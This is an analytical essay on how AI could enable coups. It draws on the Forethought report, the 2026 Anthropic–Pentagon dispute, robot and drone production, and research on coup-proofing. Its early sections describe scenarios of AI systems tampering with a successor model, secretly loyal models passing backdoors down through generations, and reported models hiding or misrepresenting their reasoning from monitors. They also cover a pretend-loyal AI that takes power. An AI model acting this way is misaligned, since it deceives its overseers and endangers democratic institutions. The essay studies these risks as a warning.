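An openly loyal AI workforce could come about without any plot. In one scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers object that these would slow the work. The system later agrees to tamper with the company's next model because no law forbids the tampering. In another scenario, a popular president has government agencies install systems that put presidential directives first, with only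 minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and the systems take over their work.

Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to win many of these arguments because leaders have legitimate authority. It is also hard to specify when a machine should disobey them. A system told to follow both the law and the president needs a rule for a crisis in which the president and the courts disagree about what the law is.

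This risk factor also applies to slow executive aggrandizement. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers in full because they lack the staff. A president could use cheap AI labor to investigate every minor offense by an opponent while ignoring the same offenses by allies. This would take no robots and no plainly illegal orders, so it probably requires less advanced AI than anything else in the report.

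An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve one person or group against its declared users. In the report's main example, a chief executive first replaces the people who build the company's models, and who might have noticed a hidden loyalty being added, with obedient AI. The executive then orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation builds the loyalty into its successors, and eventually an army buys one of them.

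Repeated testing would help less than it seems to, because audits can share a blind spot. Suppose auditors have a 30% chance of finding the loyalty in any one generation. If the audits are independent, the loyalty has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of surviving five generations. But if every audit uses the same method and has the same blind spot, its chance of surviving all five stays at 70%.

A single company, or a few people inside one, could gain exclusive access to the best models. Davidson and colleagues expect that fewer companies will be able to afford these models and that the leading company will pull ahead once AI can do AI research. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Inside a company, managers might restrict a dangerous model to a handful of people and exempt themselves from monitoring.

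In one of their scenarios for a traditional coup, most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack it and have it tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and cannot be stopped. In the coordination model, this would raise every commander's estimate of the plotters' chances at the same time, much as a radio broadcast does. It would work only if the officers trusted the system more than what a colleague told them by phone.

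### What AI does in companies and governments now

By late 2026, AI had reached the level the argument assumes in some fields but not in most. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies' internal models did not yet surpass people in virtually every field, but that their recent progress in mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers. It also reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The progress in cybersecurity is more relevant to coups than the progress in mathematics, because hacking would help people seize a state.

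AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but people still direct and check its work. An episode in June 2026 suggests that the companies still needed these people. After the US government barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) warned that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. An owner who dismissed the staff to act alone would probably have had the same problem.

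Exclusive access is the risk factor with the most direct evidence. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many doubted that the models could be released without serious harm. Whatever the reason for withholding a model, outsiders cannot use or study it. Mills's sources described a gap between the companies and the public, but not executives secretly using models that their own staff could not, so that part of the argument remains hypothetical.

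The same sources said that the strongest models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. This ought to deter an owner who needs an obedient workforce. Davidson and colleagues answer that a system that only pretended to be loyal could fool the owner, and that the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. They also accept that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable. Many employees already know about the problem, so for now it probably works as a deterrent. Better methods of control would weaken that deterrent, though they would make the models safer in other ways.

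Published experiments relevant to hidden loyalties show that developers can train a model to conceal a disposition and that auditors can sometimes find it. They do not show whether the training or the auditing would work with much more capable systems.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts about government use of frontier AI that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon disputed. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. A special version, Claude Gov, followed in March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The order does not describe any agency or military unit that works without people, and nothing in this record shows a government workforce loyal to one leader.

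Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than SpaceX has over Starshield. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what officials asked it. Anthropic's usage limits existed only in the contract, and the company might never have known if Pentagon staff had broken them. The cloud company that hosts a delivered model may still be able to cut off access to it.

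An owner in Anthropic's position could therefore not turn a model against the government after delivering it. Any secret loyalty would have to be in the model before delivery, which makes testing at that point unusually important. According to the order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new model by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its behavior with that of other models and of people. Davidson and colleagues think that good behavior in tests is not enough, because a secretly loyal system could behave well until it received instructions to act. They want auditors to examine the training data, the code and the model's internal workings as well.

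### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He also said AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

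On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. A court later pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

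Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with it. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using it. Civilian agencies could evidently manage without Claude, at least for a while, so Anthropic had little of what Lunić calls switch power over them. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers and that they had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

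The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no fair chance to respond first. The evidence included an email about a new contract with Anthropic, in which a senior Pentagon official wrote "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk.

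A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the second law on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. It found that officials had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

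An AI company refused the US government and survived. It lost its defense contracts and told the courts that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but it later sold shares to the public. The government did not carry out its threat to force the company to comply, so nobody knows whether compulsion would have worked.

The refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because officials had other suppliers and kept using their existing Claude models during the phase-out. The publicity may have had a larger effect. The public learned that the Pentagon would not accept a contractual ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and judges then examined the reasons for punishing the company that had insisted on one. In a self-coup, a public refusal of this kind could give legislators and judges early warning, even if the president soon found a more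 willing supplier.

The Pentagon maintained that it wanted only lawful uses. That limit depends on who decides what is lawful. During a declared emergency, the government's own lawyers would usually decide first, and a court might take weeks to correct them.

Hegseth objected that unelected executives were trying to gain a veto over military operations, a concern that anyone worried about owner-led coups should take seriously in principle. One Pentagon official recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the limits. However, Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Refusing to sell a product for two purposes is also very different from directing an army.

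For coups led by a sitting ruler, the appeals court's caution is the more worrying part of the record. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, and they described the harm to Anthropic as financial and "relatively contained". A president attempting a self-coup would probably also claim an emergency, and a company seeking quick protection from the courts might likewise be refused.

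### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

The White House and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. A White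 House official called the order a last resort "after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, but he thought the legal basis for this order was plausible. Export law lets the department impose a license requirement by letter, without notice or public comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not adequately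 cover such use.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed trusted partners on a list, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI had confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this limited release to pressure from the administration.

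The order shows that the US government can take a leading AI product off the market in one evening, without a judge or a vote in Congress. American officials can easily put pressure on the companies that run these models, much as Myanmar's army could on Telenor's technicians, though the American officials did not need armed force. The order does not show that the government could force a company to build something. A few people can withdraw a model in a few hours, but training one to favor the president would take many engineers and months of work, and any of those engineers could object.

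The order was a weaker defense against an owner than it looks. It cut off Anthropic's customers, but according to the company, its American employees could still use both models. A chief executive using an internal model to plot a coup would have lost revenue but kept the model. To stop that person, the government would have had to arrest people or take control of the computers.

For a few days, officials decided which organizations could use one of the world's most capable models. Nobody has shown that they chose these organizations for political reasons, but a president could use the same power to deny the best AI to newspapers, opposition parties and lawyers while keeping it for government agencies. The rules offer little protection against this. An executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, but the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that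 the Fable order imposed it anyway. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing new models by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Objections and replies

Published critiques of the Forethought report seem scarce, but several objections are easy to state, and the events of 2026 are relevant to most of them.

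Competition is a reason to doubt that anyone will have exclusive access. Several companies make frontier models, and open models, which anyone can download and run, are some way behind. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous. But they argue that a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader would make much more progress in those months. They infer this from how fast they expect AI to improve, and no company has yet gained that kind of lead.

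Competition also protects against owners better than it protects against rulers. Suppose that four companies supply the army with equal amounts of AI. An owner who had corrupted one company's systems would control a quarter of the army's AI. But a president who wants help with an abuse needs only one willing company. If each company would independently refuse with a probability of 0.7, a president with one possible supplier would find help 30% of the time, and a president with four would find it 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, of the time. The Pentagon's position in February 2026 was close to the case with four suppliers. The companies' decisions are unlikely to be independent, however, because the others saw what happened to Anthropic, which could have made them more cautious about refusing.

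Employees can refuse to take part, or tell outsiders. Mills based her article on conversations with more than two dozen people. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in the Pentagon case. Talking is easier than refusing. Some of Mills's sources thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, but there was no sign that training had stopped. Davidson and colleagues accept that employees are a check today. They worry that automation will remove this check, perhaps so gradually that no single dismissal looks alarming. If they are right, employees have the most influence now, while the companies still need them.

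States can arrest plotters, seize data centers and regulate companies. These powers are probably decisive against an owner who acts openly, as the speed of Anthropic's compliance in June suggests. They work less well against a secret plan, because officials have to know what to look for. The government apparently learned of the flaw in Fable from one of Anthropic's business partners rather than its own inspectors. State powers also offer no protection when the person attempting the coup commands the police.

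AI models might refuse unlawful orders, as they already refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined to answer some questions about disease from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to remove the obstacle. That was sensible, but it shows that a supplier can loosen a model's refusals when a government customer asks. The flaw that Amazon reportedly found suggests that determined users can also get around refusals.

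Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They concede that this is difficult. Many steps toward a coup resemble ordinary lobbying or security work, and a model may not know enough about the situation to judge whether an order is legal. Governments may not want such models either. At the hearing in the Pentagon case, one of the judges who later ruled against Anthropic said officials could reasonably see Claude as a risk because it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same concern would apply to a model that refused an illegal order from the president.

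Governments can also abuse the fear of hidden loyalties. In its memorandum against Anthropic, the Pentagon warned that Claude was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The California court found nothing in the record to explain how a backdoor would work, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the version of the report posted on the Alignment Forum, raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that a cynical government could use the danger as a reason to put its own allies in charge of AI companies. The Pentagon case makes this more plausible, because officials used a danger common to all suppliers against the one that had refused them.

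Legitimacy is probably the hardest thing to automate. At first, ministries and banks would have little reason to obey an owner with a loyal AI workforce, just as they had little reason to obey Prigozhin. Davidson and colleagues argue that machines could eventually do the work of everyone who went on strike or resigned, after which the new ruler would not need public consent. Even if they are right, legislators must first fund the systems, generals must accept them, and officials must hand over their passwords and their work. A president can ask for all of this in the name of efficiency or national defense, but a company's owner has to persuade the government to ask for it or deceive everyone involved for years.

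## Robots and drones: could company-controlled machines replace soldiers?

AI could plan a takeover or do a tax office's paperwork, but it can't arrest a legislator or guard a ministry. Coup-makers have needed armed people for that, and they sometimes refuse, as army and KGB units did in Moscow in 1991. A plotter with a loyal AI workforce would still need soldiers who might refuse, unless machines could do their work too.

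### Humanoid robots in 2026

Manufacturers shipped somewhere between 19,000 and 41,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, depending on who counted:

| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 | Increase on a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | 272% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | Nearly 300% |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | 432% |
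| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 by Chinese companies alone | Not given |
| A Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 by China, 97% of the world total | Not given |

Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives IDC's count, and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives the highest. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the other three, and China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026) adds the growth rate for the lowest. The counts may differ partly because they use different definitions of a humanoid, for example on whether to include robots on wheels. The Chinese bodies also have an interest in reporting a high number. IDC's figure is near the middle and is probably the safest to use.

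Chinese companies made most of the robots by all of the counts, and more than 97% of them according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The largest, AgiBot, shipped over 8,600. Tesla had built only hundreds of its Optimus robots by August and was not selling them, according to an article on the investor site Webull.

It is much less clear what the robots can do without help. Tao and Zhang, writing for the state-run Global Times, report the industry committee's view that humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use. But another state outlet, covering the same committee, described robots working on trial factory lines (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). At a Beijing robot show that week, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt and demonstrated a power facility inspection.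 These are repetitive jobs in places that engineers can prepare in advance, unlike a street full of protesters. Demonstrations can also mislead. At a Tesla event in 2024, people remotely operated some of the Optimus robots that chatted with guests.

Musk expects useful Optimus robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Some roboticists think the humanoid design is a mistake. RJ Scaringe, who runs a rival carmaker and chairs a robotics company, argues in BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) that the human body did not evolve for factory work. His objection is weaker for police work, much of which happens on stairs and in rooms built for people, than for combat, where flying machines already do much of the killing.

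### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine makes far more military drones than the world makes humanoid robots. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky put its output at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Most of these are small and fly short distances. In August, Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day, according to *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026). That is roughly 110,000 a year, or about 1% of the total.

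Ukraine's drone output is still growing quickly, though a widely repeated figure exaggerates the growth. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries to the defense ministry's procurement agency rose to almost 3.7 times the previous year's level. This is an increase of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it covers deliveries to one agency rather than total production.

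Most Ukrainian drones still need a pilot. Once a person has chosen a target, some can follow it by themselves at the end of the flight, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link. But the drones that fell in October 2026, when SpaceX's speed limit cut their satellite connection, evidently could not keep flying without it. A drone unit therefore still depends on people who can refuse an order, although it may need fewer of them than an infantry unit with the same firepower.

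Drones also do only part of a soldier's job. An attack drone can kill a minister or frighten a crowd off a square, but it can't check papers at a roadblock or hold a prisoner. Most attack drones destroy themselves when they hit something. A plotter could use drones to make a capital dangerous for everyone, including the officials he needed, and still be unable to govern it.

### How many robots would it take?

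A democracy of 40 million people with 300 police officers and 300 active soldiers per 100,000 inhabitants, roughly typical of Europe, would have 240,000 police and soldiers in all. If the second half of 2026 matches the first half on IDC's count, the world will ship 50,000 humanoids that year. If a single buyer got every robot and each replaced one person, they would replace 50,000 of the 240,000. Today's humanoids are not weapons and cannot do police work, so this comparison concerns numbers only.

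On these assumptions, a year of world output would replace about a fifth of the country's police and soldiers. If output grows by a factor g each year, the number of years until annual output reaches 240,000 is

n = ln(240,000 / current output) / ln(g)

| Starting output | Growth of 50% a year | Doubling each year | Growth of 272% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole world, 50,000 | 3.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
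| AgiBot alone, about 17,200 | 6.5 years | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |

The last column uses the slowest of the three measured growth rates. Such rates rarely last, because quadrupling an output of 5,000 is much easier than quadrupling one of 500,000. But they are possible. Zelensky promised a million drones a year in December 2023, and Ukraine reached ten million a year about two and a half years later, although drones are far simpler than humanoids and a government at war was buying them.

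Growth could be even faster if AI becomes able to replace human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade and lead to explosive industrial expansion. But the paper predicts a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Teaching a machine to restrain a struggling person without injuring anyone seems to require such experiments.

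The one-for-one assumption may overstate how many robots are needed. It takes about five people to staff one post around the clock, but two robots might do it by taking turns recharging. If so, 96,000 robots would match the whole force, and doubling would bring annual output to that level within a year.

A plotter may also need far fewer than that, as the mercenary Bob Denard's 50 men showed in the Comoros. AgiBot currently makes 2,000 robots, enough for a palace guard, in about six weeks. That force could not police a country of 40 million, but it could carry out orders that soldiers had refused if the operation were limited to one building and one night. Robots' limited abilities are therefore a much bigger obstacle than their numbers, and a single technical advance could remove that obstacle faster than any of the growth rates above suggest.

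### Who controls a machine after it is sold

Someone who buys a rifle controls it completely, but a robot's maker usually keeps updating its software and may be able to stop or steer it remotely. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Musk told Tesla's shareholders in December 2026 that company staff were using remote control to move stuck Cybercabs, its two-seat driverless cars. Tesla had not finished the software that would let owners do this themselves. If Tesla's Optimus robots work the same way, the company would keep considerable control over them after selling them.

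Governments have argued about this kind of dependence before. In March 2025, after the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, European politicians and commentators asked whether Washington could switch off the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. Critics answered that the United States hardly needed one, because the jets depend on American software updates, mission data and spare parts.

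Both sides could be right, but the difference between their claims matters in a coup. A fleet without updates or parts deteriorates over weeks or months, and by then a coup has usually succeeded or failed. A manufacturer that can only withhold updates therefore has leverage over an army at war but very little during a coup. A manufacturer that can disable the machines remotely can do so at once, which could decide the outcome, and if it can also give them orders, it commands a force of its own.

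An army can insist on running the machines itself, much as the Pentagon ran Anthropic's model on its own systems, but the software it receives could still have hidden loyalties. Households and factories have less bargaining power and more use for the maker's help, so civilian robots will probably stay connected to the maker. The largest fleets under a company's direct control may therefore be unarmed.

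Robots have no ambitions of their own, so a ruler might want them as guards to escape the guardianship dilemma. But if the manufacturer kept remote access, he would have to trust its owner and engineers as he once had to trust his generals.

### Musk's votes at Tesla

On an earnings call in October 2025, Musk told investors that he was not comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. He said he meant influence, not control, and that he worried about being ousted after he had built it. The remark is poor evidence of any political aim, because Musk uses the phrase for a workforce that would take over physical labor, and he was asking shareholders to approve a pay package at the time. But he evidently thinks it matters who can direct a very large number of robots.

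His voting power has grown since then. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, filed in spring 2026, lists his stake as 20.3% at the end of 2025. This includes options on 304 million shares from a 2018 pay award, which the Delaware Supreme Court restored in December 2025. Without those options, he had about 13% of the votes, based on the filing's figures. By August 2026 he had reportedly converted the options into shares he can vote immediately, although he must stay at Tesla until January 2028 to keep them.

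The company says this is because it needs to keep Musk. In August 2025, its directors gave him an interim award to deliver what the filing called "the voting influence that Mr. Musk had stated that he desires". He forfeited that award after the court restored the older one.

A larger award, which shareholders approved in November 2025, could give him 424 million more shares in 12 equal parts. He gets the votes on each part when Tesla reaches a certain market value and meets another goal from a list that includes delivering a million robots. Until he earns a part, its shares are voted in the same proportions as everyone else's, so they don't add to his influence. If he earned all 12 parts and nothing else changed, he would have about 29% of the votes.

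That is far below his 82.3% at SpaceX, and Tesla's other shareholders can outvote him. Changing the company's rules is harder, because some changes need two thirds of all shares, including those whose owners don't vote. Holders of 73.6% of the shares took part in a 2025 vote on loosening these rules, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*. At that turnout, the voters other than Musk would now hold only about 54% of all shares, so he could block such changes alone. US regulators have also cleared a program that automatically casts participating small investors' votes with the board, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*. Shareholders re-elected Musk as a director on December 3, 2026.

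A merger between Tesla and SpaceX could matter more than any of this. If SpaceX bought Tesla and kept its own share structure, Musk would hold most of the votes over a satellite network, a frontier AI developer and a robot factory. Both boards have formed committees to explore a merger, though Tesla's chair said at the December meeting that there was no agreement yet. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, expects a merger to dilute every shareholder's holdings except Musk's.

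### Could machines make coups harder?

A colonel who turns against the government can take his battalion with him, but he could not take machines that needed a code from the capital before they would move. American nuclear weapons have had similar coded locks since the 1960s, to stop the people who hold the weapons from using them without permission. The locks do not restrain a president, who can give that permission.

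Suppose an army has ten commanders, each with a 2% chance of attempting a coup in any year, and half of all attempts succeed. The chance of at least one successful coup is then about 10% a year. Now suppose one office controls every machine, its holder also has a 2% chance of attempting a coup, and the attempt is certain to succeed. The risk falls to 2% a year. On these numbers, central control would be much safer unless the certainty of success made the person in charge about five times as likely to try.

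Whether a central lock on weapons helps depends on who is likely to attempt a coup. In a country with rebellious officers, such as Niger, it might prevent many attempts. In rich democracies, a sitting president is a more likely threat than rebellious officers, so central control would worsen the main danger while guarding against a rarer one. It would also give a hacker, or a disloyal engineer at the manufacturer, a single point to attack.

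Machines can also record who gave each order, which might deter officials who expect to be taken to court afterwards. But these records help only if someone can make the company hand them over, and SpaceX has not published any that show who set Starshield's speed limit.

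## Safeguards in the state and armed forces: what has stopped coups

Rulers divided and monitored their armies long before weapons had coded locks. These precautions protect whoever is in power, and many of the best-known examples kept dictators in office for decades. Constitutional governments rely more on judges, legislators, and officers who refuse illegal orders. These people can also protect a country from its own president.

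### Rival forces and loyal relatives

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made their governments hard to overthrow. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power in November 1970 and kept it until he died in 2000.

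Quinlivan found the same five measures in all three countries. The rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and to members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second armed force beside the regular army. They set up several security agencies that spied on the army and on one another, each with its own line of communication to the leader. They encouraged technical skill in the regular army, and they paid for all of this. The separate lines of communication are the most exposed to private control, because they all depend on one company if the army, the second force and the security agencies use its network.

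The size of a trusted group limits how many security personnel a ruler can recruit from it. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which the Assads belonged, made up 12% of the population. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of Syrians, so recruiting every Alawite man of that age would have produced about 14 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States had slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000, and Northern Ireland needed as many as 20 police and soldiers per 1,000 during its conflict.

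Saddam Hussein's tribe was only 0.1% of Iraq's population. By the same method, it could supply about 0.14 men per 1,000 Iraqis. Each man would have had to do the work of about 14 to match the American ratio, and about 140 to match Northern Ireland's. Saddam therefore had to share power with a much larger group. If machines multiplied what each loyal person could do, a much smaller group could rule a country.

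Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his study can't show how often the same measures failed elsewhere. But neither Saddam nor the Assad family fell to a coup. An American invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Bashar al-Assad in 2024.

A country may avoid coups because its government faces little underlying risk or because the government protects itself well, which is known as coup-proofing. Sweden and Assad's Syria both went decades without a successful coup, but only Sweden's government would have been safe without coup-proofing. Belkin and Schofer therefore proposed a measure of structural coup risk, meaning the lasting conditions that make a government vulnerable. They based it on the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and the country's record of past coups, and left out immediate triggers and coup-proofing.

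Coup-proofing may also spread the risk of a coup over a longer reign. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but that a ruler's risk of falling to one at some point remained high. For example, a ruler who faces a 10% risk each year for 5 years has a 41% chance of losing power in a coup, about the same as the 40% chance for a ruler who faces a 2.5% risk each year for 20 years.

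### Fewer attempts, or more failures?

Rulers who counterbalance the army with rival security forces might deter coup plotters or defeat them. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) tested both possibilities with data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but they were no less common. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

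De Bruin argues that guards and militarized police expect a military government to disband or demote them, so some fight. Twelve of the 16 coups in her case studies failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her later book. The threat of armed resistance explained the outcomes better than the difficulty of coordinating several forces did.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found nearly the reverse in data for 1975–1999. Dividing the armed forces was associated with fewer coup attempts up to about two equally strong organizations, but further division was associated with a higher risk of attempts. They found no reliable effect on whether attempts succeeded.

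The usual way to measure this division is an effective number of forces,

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one force's share of the total. An army with 90% of the soldiers and a guard with 10% give N = 1.22, while two equal forces give N = 2. A large N may not mean much, however, if one general commands all of the forces.

A third study, Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covered 1961–2000. According to Sudduth's *Coup-proofing and civil war* (2016), Powell found that larger paramilitary forces, relative to the army, were associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successes, but that the effective number of forces made no difference.

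| Study | Measure | Attempts | Success of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell | Size of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |
| Powell | Effective number of forces | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Effective number of forces | Fewest at about two equal forces | No reliable effect |
| De Bruin | Forces outside military command | No fewer, and more just after a new force appears | Less likely |

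De Bruin's result on coup success is the most convincing of these, mainly because of how she measured counterbalancing. The other studies used yearly tables of the world's armed forces, which often don't show whether a force answers to the army. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) explains that for her book she used more than 2,200 sources to establish who commanded each force in 110 countries over fifty years. Whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts is less certain. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wrote that his own research had also left him unimpressed with its power to prevent coups.

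The rise in coup attempts after a ruler creates a new force has two possible causes. Officers may resent the new rival and act before it grows strong, or a ruler who already expects a coup may hurry to create the force. De Bruin concedes that she cannot distinguish between them with her data. The kind of force seems to matter, since new militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police made no significant difference.

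A hypothetical example shows what a ruler might gain from a new guard. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the risk of a successful coup is 2% a year. A new guard doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year but permanently cuts the success rate to 30%. The risk of a successful coup rises to 2.4% in the first year and then falls to 1.2% a year. Over five years it totals about 7% instead of 10%, although the country should expect slightly more coup attempts.

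Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that, in the Middle East and North Africa, the best way to prevent coups depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers lead them. Guards can also attack the ruler they protect, as Niger's presidential guard did in 2023.

### The price of a divided army

An army organized to prevent coups often fights badly. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), Pilster and Böhmelt compared pairs of opponents and found that attackers that had done more coup-proofing than the defender lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed. Pilster and Böhmelt argue that coup-proofing leaves an army with worse leaders, less initiative and less practice at coordinating its units.

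In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge traces the damage to how an army promotes officers, trains, arranges command and shares information. She compares North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq. Saddam promoted loyal officers over able ones and restricted training and communication between commanders, and his army performed poorly against Iran. When he began to fear that he would lose power if he lost the war, he promoted on merit and let commanders talk to one another. The army improved quickly in 1987–88. This change within Iraq is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because most other things about Iraq stayed the same.

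Weak armies also encourage rebellion. Powell (2017) found that civil wars in 49 African states between 1970 and 2000 were more likely to begin where rulers had divided their forces. The paper uses Mali as an example. In 2012 soldiers there complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré was not serious about fighting rebels in the north. His effort to calm a mutiny at an army base ended in a coup, which coup-proofing had apparently helped cause.

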